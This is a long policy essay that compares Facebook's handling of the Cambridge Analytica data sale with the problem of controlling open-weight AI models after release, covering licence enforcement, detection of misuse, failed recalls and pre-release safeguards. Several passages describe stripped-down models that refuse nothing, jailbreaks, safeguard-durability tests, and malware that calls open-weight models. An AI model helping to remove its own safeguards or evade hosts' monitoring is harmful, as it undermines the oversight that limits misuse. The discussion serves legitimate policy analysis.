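The senators worried mostly about criminals. To enforce a licence against a fraudster, Meta would have to learn of the fraud, work out that the text came from its model, discover who sent it, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. The fraudster would also need to have something to lose. Meta could fail at any of these steps, and it would probably fail to identify its model in most cases, because an email doesn't show which model wrote it.

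Counting downloads does not help much. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, showed 136,783 downloads in a month for one compressed version of Muse Glimmer, but one person may have downloaded it ten times, and another may have copied it for a whole office.

A developer can ask people to identify themselves before downloading a model's weights. Mixpeek, which sells search software, describes Muse Spark Open as gated on Hugging Face, which usually means that people must log in, share their contact details and accept the terms. This is quite close to Facebook's ticked box, and some people may give false names.

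Defenders of such licences answer that the terms bind companies with assets a court could seize and reputations to protect, and were never meant to stop criminals, who ignore laws as well. A bank's lawyers read a licence before the bank builds anything on the model, and a company that hosts models for paying customers doesn't want a public dispute with the developer. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* mentions that some API providers already offer Muse Spark Open, and Meta can find such businesses through their advertisements.

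I think this answer is right about the businesses it describes. For the same reason, commercial terms like the $20 million limit are probably the easiest to enforce, and licences should work better against the kind of misuse in the Facebook case than against the kind the senators feared. Profiling millions of voters for a campaign takes a contract, a budget and staff, whereas a fraudster needs only the model.

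But a company that dislikes Meta's terms can also choose another model, such as one of DeepSeek's, which have permissive licences without Meta's revenue limit. And Kogan was the sort of person the defenders have in mind, with a post at a famous university and a registered company, yet he sold the data anyway. The risk to their reputation deters people only if they expect someone to find out.

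## How Facebook learned of the transfer in 2015, and how misuse of weights comes to light

Facebook found out about Kogan's sale from a newspaper. By then some of its employees had been suspicious of Cambridge Analytica for almost three months, and people still disagree about how close those suspicions were to the truth.

### From a rumour to a confirmed breach

On 22 September 2015 a Facebook employee described Cambridge Analytica in an email as a "sketchy (to say the least) data modeling company", according to CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election*. The SEC alleged that staff in the political advertising group asked that month for an investigation into possible scraping (automated collection of data from web pages without permission) by Cambridge Analytica, a client of Facebook's advertising business.

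In *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion*, Grewal (2019), Facebook's deputy general counsel, wrote that the suspicion began with a rumour from one of Cambridge Analytica's competitors. The rumour concerned only data that anyone could see on a public profile, and an engineer who looked into it found no evidence. Grewal called the scraping rumour and Kogan's sale "two distinct issues" and said the company had testified under oath that it did not know of the sale until December. The SEC's chronology is compatible with this account. The SEC treats the September request as a red flag about the firm but does not allege that anyone at Facebook then knew what Kogan had sold.

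Shareholders who sued Facebook go further, alleging that the September inquiry stalled until the *Guardian* published its report. Their complaint, which the parties reprinted for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), says policy staff had asked for the ID number of the app involved, and the advertising staff did not have one. That could plausibly have stalled the inquiry, because Facebook could look up what a given app had requested, but the advertising staff had only the name of a company that had got its data from somebody else's app.

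Facebook had better clues available. Two days after the "sketchy" email, Kogan chaired a panel at a workshop in Cambridge where his business partner, Joseph Chancellor, explained how to predict people's personalities from their "likes". In November, Facebook paid Kogan for a week of consulting. He later told *60 Minutes* that he had taught Facebook's staff lessons from the dataset he had collected for Cambridge Analytica. Facebook confirmed to CNN that it also hired Chancellor that November.

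If Kogan's story is accurate, some people at Facebook had heard of the dataset before the *Guardian* wrote about it. But Kogan had an obvious interest in showing that Facebook had not minded. The people who enforced the Platform Policy were probably not at his talk, and researchers listening to a talk about survey methods may not have wondered whether he was allowed to sell the data.

On 11 December 2015 the *Guardian* reported that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using psychological profiles based on data from tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not given permission. A Facebook spokesman promised "swift action" against companies that misused people's information. A Facebook employee asked colleagues to speed up their review of Cambridge Analytica because the firm was "now a PR issue".

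The review then took about a week. On the day of the article, the employee who administered the Platform Policy contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, and within days both confirmed that Kogan had turned users' data into personality scores and given the scores to the firm. On 17 December Cambridge Analytica's chief data officer asked Facebook to confirm that his firm had not broken Facebook's terms. A policy manager replied the next day that it was "clear that these policies have been violated" and told the firm to delete the scores and anything derived from them.

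Facebook needed little more than the right two names to start asking questions, but the answers it got were incomplete. Cambridge Analytica said it had received personality scores. Six months later, in June 2016, Kogan signed a settlement with Facebook and disclosed that he had also given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and some page "likes" for the same 30 million or so people. Cambridge Analytica acknowledged this in writing only in April 2017.

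### What Facebook knew and whom it told

Facebook had more warnings in 2016. According to the SEC, employees circulated a video in which Cambridge Analytica's chief executive promoted its ability to target voters by personality. In October, Facebook's lawyers discussed a *Washington Post* article reporting that Cambridge Analytica combined psychological tests with "likes" from social media. From August to November, some of the political advertising staff knew that the company was naming its Facebook ad audiences after personality traits.

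None of this proves that the firm was still using Kogan's data, since a company can guess at personality from other records, such as magazine subscriptions. But it gave Facebook good reason to ask again. The D.C. Attorney General's *Complaint for Violations of the Consumer Protection Procedures Act* (2018) alleges that Facebook's own policy let it audit apps, but that it never audited Kogan or Cambridge Analytica. It also alleges that Facebook employees worked alongside Cambridge Analytica's staff in presidential campaigns that year, and so "knew, or should have known" that the campaigns were using the data. It is easier to believe that Facebook should have known than that it knew.

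According to the SEC, more than 30 Facebook employees learned of the transfer, including senior managers in communications, legal, operations, policy and privacy. During the same period, Facebook described such misuse as something that might happen in nine quarterly and annual reports to investors. In January 2016, weeks after Kogan's confirmation, it warned that if developers did not protect data properly, users' information "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed".

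The SEC mostly described a failure of procedure rather than a conspiracy. Facebook had no set way of reporting Platform Policy violations to the people who drafted its filings. Some employees who knew about Kogan attended the quarterly meetings where staff decided what to disclose, but nobody raised the matter. Facebook did not tell its auditors or its outside disclosure lawyers either.

The statements to journalists are harder to explain in this way, because the SEC alleged that the communications group knew about the violation. In February 2017 the group pointed reporters to Cambridge Analytica's claim that it "does not use data from Facebook". In March it told them that Facebook's investigation had "not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing". The shareholders' complaint quotes a longer version, published in the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail*, that limited the denial to Cambridge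 Analytica's work on the Leave and Trump campaigns. The longer version is easier to defend, since what Facebook had confirmed was a sale of data in 2014 and 2015. But a reader of either version would have concluded that Facebook had investigated Cambridge Analytica and found nothing.

In March 2018 the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* told Facebook that they were about to publish. Facebook published its own statement first, on the evening of Friday 16 March, 27 months after the original report. In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Grewal (2018) wrote that Kogan had "lied to us" and that the company was suspending him, Cambridge Analytica and the whistleblower, Christopher Wylie. The next morning Facebook added that calling the matter a data breach was "completely false", saying that nobody had broken into its systems and everyone involved had consented. By the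 following Friday its shares had fallen nearly 14%.

Courts have not tested most of this. Facebook settled the SEC's case in 2019 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the other two complaints also give only the plaintiffs' side. But the two most important dates are not in dispute. Facebook says it learned of the sale in December 2015, and its first public acknowledgement is still on its website. The open questions are whether Facebook should have known sooner and whether it kept quiet on purpose.

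### Not seeing, not pressing and not telling

Facebook failed in three ways that people often treat as one. It did not detect Kogan passing on the data. After it learned of the transfer, it did not press him or Cambridge Analytica for proof of what they held, and it did not tell its users or investors.

Facebook's failure to notice the transfer was partly unavoidable, because the data was already on Kogan's own computers when he passed it on. But Facebook could have seen that he was likely to misuse the data. It had records of everything the app had requested, and it had refused his application for extended permissions in 2014. The D.C. Attorney General alleged that the app's own terms, which Facebook did not read, told users that Kogan could use their data commercially. A developer that publishes weights has no comparable records, so its failure to notice misuse is largely unavoidable.

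A company can press for proof only if it knows whom to press. Facebook had Kogan's name, his agreement to its rules, and control of an advertising account that Cambridge Analytica badly needed, so it had much more leverage than it used. A developer of open weights has such leverage only over the businesses that its licence can reach.

A developer that publishes model weights can still disclose any misuse it discovers. Facebook stayed silent by choice, or at least out of bad habit, and an AI company can do better. But it will often have less to disclose, because a developer that learns criminals are using its model generally doesn't know who the victims are.

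### What a developer can see after publishing

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can count downloads and read whatever people choose to publish about the model. Many people upload adapted versions to sites such as Hugging Face, write papers about them or complain about faults in public. The developer can therefore learn that somebody has trained its model on legal documents or made it better at Welsh.

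It can also see people removing its safeguards. The Transformer article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* reports that users could go to Hugging Face and download versions of Llama that refused nothing, and cites a study that put the cost of removing Llama 2's safety training at $200. But the uploader's page shows only that the altered model exists, not whether the people downloading it are fraudsters or novelists tired of refusals.

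The developer cannot see how people use the weights. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers to summarise patients' notes sends the developer no data, which may be why it chose an open model. The same privacy protects someone who uses the model to write threatening letters. A developer could put monitoring code in the software it supplies with the weights, but users could run the weights with other software.

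### How the Chinese military's use of Llama came out

The best-known misuse of an open-weight model came to light because the people involved published a paper about it. In November 2024, the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described a paper by six Chinese researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

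The same day, Cheung (2024), an analyst whom Reuters had quoted, published a longer account, *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, which identified several other papers in Chinese journals. Researchers at a state aviation company had used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, and reported that this raised the simulated pilot's scores by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at a state arms manufacturer had explored using it to control troops in computer war games, and police researchers had proposed using it to summarise reports and classify incidents.

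It is unclear how much any of this achieved. The ChatBIT team compared its model with Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on BLEU and ROUGE, two measures that essentially count how many words a model's answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT did better, and it also gave a fuller answer to a question about a US Army laboratory. One would expect this after training a model on military questions, and it is little evidence of the model's value in a war. Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities or whether anyone had put it into service. The team had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a vice president at Meta called "a drop in the ocean". She had an interest in playing it down, but she was probably right about the quantity. Cheung writes of Llama-based models "deployed" for policing, though researchers were still studying the local example he gives, in Yueqing.

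It is not even certain which model the team used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 and say Meta released it in February 2023, but that is when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung's description mixes up the two in a similar way. The difference matters because Llama 2's terms banned military use, whereas a team working from the leaked files of the first LLaMA might not have accepted any terms.

Nobody at Meta appears to have found the paper before outsiders did. Cheung dates it to March 2024 and Reuters to June, so it had been available for at least four months when journalists asked Meta about it. Meta's public policy director replied that any use by the People's Liberation Army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had limited ways of enforcing that policy on a public model. Transformer's reporter asked Meta how it enforced Llama's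 terms, and how often. He got no answer and could find no public case of enforcement.

In December 2015 Facebook wrote to the two parties, obtained admissions and removed an app, whereas Meta could do little more than object. This was due more to the kind of release than to Meta's attitude, because Meta had no account to close, and a letter to a Chinese military academy would have achieved very little.

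A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that the US military could use its models. The change, which the Singapore institute RSIS (2025) also discusses, did not depend on anything that had happened in China. It shows that the rule on military use was about which military used the models, and that Meta could relax it for some militaries far more easily than enforce it.

Cases are more likely to come to light when the people involved publicize their work. Academics publish because their careers depend on it, and the ChatBIT team presumably saw no reason to hide. An intelligence service that adapted the same model would not publish a paper about it. Similarly, Cambridge Analytica advertised its methods to clients, and Chancellor presented his at a workshop. A firm that bought Facebook data and kept quiet would have been much harder to catch, and some may have done so.

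### How criminal use comes out

Criminals publish less, so investigators have to infer which model they used. Transformer collected three cases involving Llama, and the evidence in each has the same weakness.

- Researchers at Indiana University examined hacking tools on sale on the dark web and concluded that criminals had "likely" exploited Llama 2 to write malicious code.
- CrowdStrike, a security company, suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in an attack on a North American financial firm in 2023.
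- Another security company came across a ransomware hacker who said that he had used Llama to sort through stolen data. He had not used it for the break-in.

These cases are uncertain, which is why they are described with the words "likely", "suspected" and "said". Each came to light through an outsider who was looking at the crime for other reasons, and none came from Meta. The third also relies on a ransomware hacker having told the truth.

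Investigators can more easily identify the model behind an attack when a malicious program calls it directly, because they can find the model's name in the code. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware, emailed to government officials, that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write its commands. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. The malware reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service. A hosted open-weight model can therefore leave logs, but they belong to the hosting company, and the attacker can switch to another host or run the model on his own machine.

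The next month the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code. Researchers at New York University then explained that the program was their experimental prototype. ESET had the file and knew which model it used, but could not tell whether it came from a university project or a criminal. OpenAI had no logs to consult, because the program was designed to run the model without sending anything to OpenAI.

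Known cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much misuse there is. They could be a small fraction of the total, since most people who misuse a model leave no trace of it. But the fact that misuse is hard to see isn't evidence that there is a lot of it. Finding Llama on a criminal's computer also doesn't show that it made any difference, since someone who writes a fraudulent email with Llama could probably have written one without it.

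### What a host can see

The company that runs a hosted model is much better placed to find misuse, because it can connect each request to an account. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations and the authorities. The attackers had already got into a small number of their targets, so the monitoring limited the damage without preventing it.

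If the group had used a downloaded model, its victims might still have detected the break-ins, but they would have seen only traffic on their own networks. They would have had no list of the other targets and no account to close. Transformer makes a similar point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. People can jailbreak hosted models too, but the host can block a jailbreak once it is known and ban whoever used it.

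Logs help a company detect misuse only if someone examines them. Facebook received every request that Kogan's app made but did not question them for more than a year. A host sees only users' exchanges with its model, not what they do with the results. If a user asks Claude for a polite letter to pensioners and then sends it as part of a fraud, the log won't show the fraud. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a company that checks conversations for spies has to process everyone else's conversations too.

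A host that finds misuse is often the only party who knows. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign or learn of attacks the company missed. Anthropic published about two months after detecting the campaign, compared with 27 months for Facebook, but the public depended on its decision to publish at all. In this respect the hosted model is closer to Facebook in 2016, when more than 30 employees knew something that users did not. By contrast, Meta could not have kept ChatBIT secret, because the paper describing it was already in a journal.

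## Trying to get the copies back

Facebook could not delete files on other people's computers, so after it confirmed in December 2015 that Kogan had sold users' data, it had to ask the people holding the data to destroy it and to say when they had. Over the next sixteen months it received three assurances that the data had been deleted. The first was wrong, and British investigators later questioned the last.

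### One promise and two certificates

The Facebook employee who handled the case told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. According to the SEC, the same employee told Cambridge Analytica to delete the personality scores, which were all the firm had admitted to having. The ICO, however, says the demand to Cambridge Analytica covered all the data and anything derived from it. Cambridge Analytica soon replied that it had deleted what Kogan had supplied, and Facebook accepted this without a signed statement.

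The first certificate came in June 2016, when Kogan settled with Facebook and certified that he had deleted all the Facebook data his app had collected. In the same document, he admitted that he had given Cambridge Analytica more than scores. This gave Facebook good reason to doubt the firm's promise, because if the firm had been wrong about what it held, it could easily have been wrong about what it had deleted. Yet Facebook did not get a certificate from Cambridge Analytica for almost another ten months.

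Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, signed that certificate on or around 3 April 2017. He certified that the firm had "permanently deleted and destroyed" all the data from Kogan's app, including data about users' friends, "from both active and redundant storage". Facebook said in its public statement of March 2018 that Wylie, the whistleblower, had also certified that he had destroyed his data.

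A signed certificate makes a person think harder before lying and gives the other side something to sue over. But it contains only what the signatory believes or wants others to believe. Nix presumably did not search the servers himself, so even an honest certificate from him could be no more reliable than his staff's work.

### What the ICO found

The ICO was able to check that work. It got a warrant on 23 March 2018, searched Cambridge Analytica's offices from 8 p.m. that day until 3 a.m., and later searched other premises. It eventually reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. It also interviewed former employees.

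Emails and accounts from staff show that they did try to delete the data. In early 2016 they ran keyword searches on the servers to find data from Kogan's company. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts that deleted more of it from linked databases and backup files. This second round removed a database named "kogan_import" and data the firm had stored with Amazon's cloud service.

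So the firm still had a database with Kogan's name on it well over a year after promising Facebook that the data was gone. The promise may have been sincere, since a keyword search finds only files whose names or contents include the chosen words. Cambridge Analytica had mixed Kogan's data into a much larger database of voter records and consumer information, where a voter's row might hold a personality score without any sign of its source.

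Staff were unsure whether the second round of deletion had worked. The ICO found emails in which they tried to establish whether they had deleted the data, and it found confusion about the quality of the process as public scrutiny increased. According to the ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018), employees told the regulator that the firm might not have deleted all of the "proprietary data models" it had built from the Facebook data. The report concluded that the firm had failed to delete all the Facebook data in good time, despite its assurances.

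The investigators also found disconnected and physically damaged servers at one location, and had to examine them component by component. The ICO did not say that anyone had damaged them to destroy evidence, though the damage looks suspicious. The company's staff stuck passwords to the office walls on Post-it notes, and a company that careless could have lost a database by accident.

### Who else had the data

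Even if Cambridge Analytica had deleted every copy it held, others would have remained. The ICO found data on servers and in Gmail accounts, some of which people had used for work. It also found evidence that Kogan had shared data, or models based on it, with the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto and Eunoia Technologies, a company owned by Wylie. It believed there might be other recipients.

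The copy held by one of these recipients may have been more useful than Cambridge Analytica's. The SEC wrote that in the autumn of 2014 Kogan gave a firm it identified only as "Company A" demographic data and every page "like" for about 30 million Americans. Cambridge Analytica received only an agreed selection of the likes, covering about 500 pages according to Phillips. Company A was probably Eunoia, because the ICO says Eunoia and SCL both received data on about 30 million US voters.

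The ICO could not always tell whether a file came from Kogan's app, partly because several companies sold similar information about American voters and some of that had leaked online. You can't tell from a list of names, birthdays and cities who compiled it. This makes any recall of data difficult, since a holder can say in good faith that a file came from somewhere else.

In July 2018 the ICO wrote that the copies outside Cambridge Analytica "potentially" called the firm's deletion certificates into question. The certificates could still have been accurate about the firm's own computers, but Facebook needed to know whether every copy was gone, and the firm could not have certified that for everyone else. Phillips wrote in November 2019 that individuals or other entities still had the data, or models based on it.

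Facebook could have done more, although probably not enough to recover everything. Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted the ICO's finding that Facebook had not done enough after December 2015 to make sure holders deleted the data, and had let SCL stay on its platform until 2018. When Facebook began its own audits, the ICO asked it to pause some so they would not interfere with the official investigation.

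Like Facebook, the ICO required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted the data. But it also had many of the machines. In October 2020 it reported that it had begun returning equipment to SCL's administrators and, where necessary, was making sure that the data and the models built from it were safely destroyed first. This was probably the most reliable deletion in the affair, and it depended on a search warrant.

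### The order to destroy the algorithms

The US Federal Trade Commission went further than Facebook had in one respect. The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data from Kogan's app and any work product that originated from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The firm also had to give the name, address and phone number of everyone it had shared the data with, and confirm all this in statements sworn under penalty of perjury.

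The reference to algorithms mattered because a firm with Kogan's trained algorithm could delete every survey answer and still profit from the data. An order covering only the original data would have left the firm with much of what it had paid for.

The list of recipients may have been an even better idea. Facebook needed one in 2015, and it might have led the company to Eunoia and the universities much sooner.

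But Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt since May 2018 and had no business left to protect. The order also covered its officers, employees and successors if they received notice of it, and Kogan and Nix separately agreed to destroy the data and the algorithms. The data had to be destroyed within ten days of the order taking effect, or, if a regulator such as the ICO held it, within ten days of its return. Such an order is much stronger against a company that still has customers and money, and the evidence that others kept copies suggests that by 2019 much of the problem lay outside the firm.

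### Facebook's review of other apps

After the reports of March 2018, Facebook also began to investigate whether other developers had misused data. Its reviewers looked into a developer's background and analysed the app's activity on Facebook. They could then question the developer, inspect its operations or ban the app.

By September 2019, Facebook's review had addressed millions of apps, and the company had suspended tens of thousands, which belonged to about 400 developers, according to its *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (2019). Facebook said the work was by no means finished. Court documents unsealed in Massachusetts on the day of the update put the number of suspended apps at 69,000, according to AppleMagazine's *Facebook Suspends Thousands Of Apps But User Impact Unclear* (2019). That is an average of more than 170 per developer.

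These numbers are weak evidence of how much data developers misused. Facebook pointed out that suspended apps had not necessarily posed a threat and that many were not live. DW's *Facebook suspends tens of thousands of apps* (2019) reported that Facebook had suspended many because their developers did not answer emails, and AppleMagazine wrote that the vast majority of suspensions had not followed any serious investigation. A developer who did not reply might have abandoned his game in 2012 or sold his users' data. Facebook banned only a few apps outright, for reasons that included sharing data improperly.

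The review was also limited to what Facebook could observe. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Facebook could not establish where most of the data had gone after it left the platform, or how anyone had used it. The department attributed this partly to Facebook's poor records and its lack of technical means to track the data. With good records, Facebook would have known which developers to ask, but it would still have had to rely on their answers.

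### How recall gets harder with more holders

The more people have a copy, the less likely it is that all of them will delete it. If n people hold a file and each deletes it with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them delete it is p^n.

If each holder has a 95% chance of deleting the file, the chance of a complete recall is:

- about 77% with five holders (0.95^5);
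- about 0.6% with 100 holders (0.95^100);
- about 5 in 10^23 with 1,000 holders (0.95^1,000).

Kogan's case had roughly five known holders, counting his own company, Cambridge Analytica, Eunoia and the two universities. With 1,000 holders, we would expect about 50 to keep the file. For an even chance that every copy is deleted, each holder would need to delete theirs with a probability of about 99.93%.

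The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured p for either kind of release. It leaves out several things, most of which make recall harder:

1. **A holder can have several copies.** If a firm has ten and finds each with probability 99%, it finds them all only about 90% of the time. Cambridge Analytica had copies on servers, in backups and in the cloud.
2. **The number of holders can grow.** Anyone who still has the file can pass it on while the recall is under way, and the person asking may never learn of the new holder.
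3. **Some holders don't want to comply.** One person with a 10% chance of deleting the file limits the chance of a complete recall to 10% at most, even if everyone else is certain to delete it. Those planning to misuse the file are also the likeliest to keep it.
4. **Holders may act together.** If 1,000 people all use one copy on a university's server, the university can delete it for everybody, and the chance is back to 95%. But an announcement that a file is about to disappear can also prompt people to save it.

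Complete recall is not always the right goal either. If 950 of 1,000 holders delete a file of personal data, far fewer people can look up Ben, the friend who never installed the app, and he is better off as long as the other 50 keep the file to themselves. With published weights, one of the 50 can put the file back online, and the 950 can download it again. The same could happen to a stolen database, but buyers usually prefer not to share it.

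### Asking people to delete weights

Some model licences require deletion, as Llama 2's does for users who break its terms. That licence does not require a certificate of deletion or let Meta inspect the user's computers, so in this respect it gives Meta less than Facebook eventually got from Nix. Muse Glimmer's licence has no deletion clause.

Adapted versions complicate this further. Under the Llama 2 licence, users own their modifications, but Meta keeps its rights in the original. A user who had trained Llama 2 on his own documents and then lost his licence would have to stop using a model that contained both his work and Meta's. The FTC avoided the equivalent problem with Cambridge Analytica by ordering the company to destroy everything derived from the data. A developer could include the same requirement in a licence, but it would discourage businesses from building on the model.

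After the LLaMA leak of 2023, most of the people with the files had never agreed to delete anything, so Meta turned to the websites that helped people find the files. That March, it sent a copyright complaint to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a page with a script for downloading the leaked weights. GitHub, which publishes the complaints it receives, took the page down. That made the weights slightly harder to find, but it didn't affect anyone who had already used the script, and the files continued to circulate on BitTorrent.

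Stanford researchers who had built a chatbot on LLaMA closed their public demonstration a few days after launching it. They could do this immediately because it ran on computers they controlled. But they left their training data and code online, and other people used them to make similar chatbots.

Developers have also withdrawn models that they published on purpose. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released the weights of its language model WizardLM-2 and removed them within about a day, explaining that it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic outputs. By then people had downloaded the files, and some uploaded them again. Microsoft had published the main versions under the Apache 2.0 license, which probably allowed this. This may be the clearest case of a failed recall, because the developer noticed its mistake almost at once and nobody had leaked anything.

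The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much older when Runway removed it from Hugging Face in August 2024. Software that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working briefly, until its users pointed it at another copy, which volunteers had already put up. The removal had little effect on people who had saved the file, and the many models adapted from the original still worked.

In late 2025, Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her, and Google said it had never intended the models for consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, and anyone could still download the weights. Removing it from the website made sense if the concern was that ordinary people would rely on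 Gemma for facts, since few of them would install a model themselves. But Google did not recall the copies people had already downloaded, which could still produce the same false answer.

Withdrawing a model can therefore reduce casual use, especially soon after release, because a person who has to search for a copy may settle for a different model. This may make withdrawal worthwhile even when complete recall is impossible. But it does least to stop the people opponents of open weights worry about most, because someone planning a crime can save the file before the withdrawal and has a stronger reason to look for another copy.

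### Limits built in before release

If a developer can't take a model back, it can try to make the copies it gives out less dangerous. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests doesn't work very well for this, because the model keeps the underlying knowledge and people can remove the refusals.

Some researchers have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences whose designers had reported promising results, and found that small changes to the test conditions could make a defence look much weaker. The designers were not necessarily at fault, since they had to pick some attacks to test against. But once the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can privately try many approaches, most of which the developer has not seen, and needs only one to work.

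A different approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model's training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the protection held through up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times better than earlier methods that altered a model after training.

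The result bears on Shevlane's argument about dividing a tool into safe and unsafe parts. Filtering seems to make the division considerably harder to undo, at least for this subject, though not permanent. Facebook did the equivalent when it stopped sending developers the friends' data, and this worked much better because a developer could not work out Ben's birthday by using more computing power.

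The researchers reported that a filtered model could still use the missing information when they supplied it, as a search engine might. A published model therefore becomes more dangerous if harmful information gets easier to find elsewhere, even though its weights haven't changed. Filtering is also less suited to harmful abilities that are close to useful ones. A developer can leave out papers on a particular pathogen more easily than it can teach a model to find security flaws for a company's engineers but not for thieves.

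Developers also make mistakes in filtering, since they have to sort an enormous amount of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a training method that steers a model towards storing a chosen kind of knowledge in one part of its weights. The developer then deletes that part before publishing the rest. Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many training steps as with an earlier removal method. But the biology test used a model with 254 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of Muse Glimmer, and it is uncertain how well the method would work in a model that people would want to download.

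Before OpenAI released its open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers trained one of them to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that this version was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, and the company went ahead with the release. This is a sensible test for an irreversible decision because it measures what a determined stranger could do with the weights, rather than how the model behaves on the day of release. However, the researchers could use only the methods they had in 2025. Someone who downloaded the weights then can apply better methods today, and OpenAI can't replace that person's copy with a safer version.

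## Closing access afterwards

A company that cannot recover the copies it has released can still stop releasing new ones. Facebook did this with data about users' friends, but it took about twenty months to carry out the decision, which it had made by August 2013.

### How Facebook ended access to friends' data

Facebook announced on 30 April 2014 at F8, its developer conference, that it would end apps' access to data about users' friends. It issued a press release that day about giving people more control over their data, and later posted the speech on YouTube. It told developers that existing apps could keep collecting friends' data until April 2015 but, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, did not tell users. Anyone who watched the speech could reasonably have thought that the collection had already ended.

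Some delay was fair to developers who had broken no rules, but Kogan's company collected all its data for SCL during this one-year grace period. The two companies signed their agreement in June 2014, ten months after Facebook had decided to end the access the agreement depended on. If Facebook had cut off friends' data on the day of the announcement, or given the extra year only to apps that passed its new review, Kogan could not have collected that data for SCL.

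On 30 April 2015 Facebook closed the first version of the Graph API to most developers. That month it gathered journalists in San Francisco to discuss the change, but it privately let more than two dozen developers keep using the old version, including gaming, retail and technology companies and the makers of dating apps. Their access lasted for months or, in some cases, years. A few had received access as a test, and Facebook left it on until June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The data varied by developer and included friends' "likes", locations, religion and relationship status.

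Users who sued Facebook allege that the list of favoured companies was far longer, running to thousands and including Airbnb, Netflix, Lyft and Spotify, and that Facebook chose them for the revenue they brought in. These claims appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re* (2019), a ruling made when the judge had to assume that they were true. The Department's figure is safer to rely on, although the two figures may cover different kinds of access.

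Facebook also kept some connections open by mistake. It had built special links for device makers and other partners, so that people could, for example, sync their friends' contact details with a phone. In late 2018, it announced that it was ending many of them. The following July, Facebook vice president Archibong (2019) wrote in *Cleaning Up Data Access for Partners* that a dozen partners could still get data through old code, and two of them, Microsoft and Sony, still received limited data about friends. Facebook had found no sign of misuse, but it learned of the problem from an outsider, even though its staff had been reviewing millions of lines of code by hand for more than a year.

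The shut-off worked for most apps. In 2014, more than 13,000 apps a day requested friends' data, so if the Department's count is right, well under 1% of that number kept their access. When Ben changed jobs in 2016, the quiz app that Ana had installed could no longer see the change. But the shut-off did not affect data that developers already had, including the profiles Kogan had sold to Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of that sale seven months after the shut-off.

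### What a hosted model gives away

Facebook Platform differs from a release of model weights in one important way because Facebook could end access on a date it chose, as the host of an AI model can. Ending access came too late to protect the data because developers could keep what the API had already sent them. How well hosting protects a model therefore depends on how much of its value users can extract from its answers.

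A single answer from a hosted model gives away very little, but someone who collects a great many answers can train another model to imitate them. This technique, called distillation, passes some of the first model's abilities to the second.

According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Meta used distillation to train Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, a much larger model that it offered only as a hosted service at the time. Muse Glimmer has less than 4% as many parameters as the version of Muse Spark that Meta later published. This is good evidence that distillation works, but weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. Meta owned the larger model, so it could generate as many answers as it liked and inspect the model's internal workings as it produced them. An outsider usually sees only the text and has to pay for it.

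Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that other developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. In Meta's August 2026 letter *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg instead defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that American open models would not lead without it. Meta would benefit from that principle, since it was trying to catch up with both companies.

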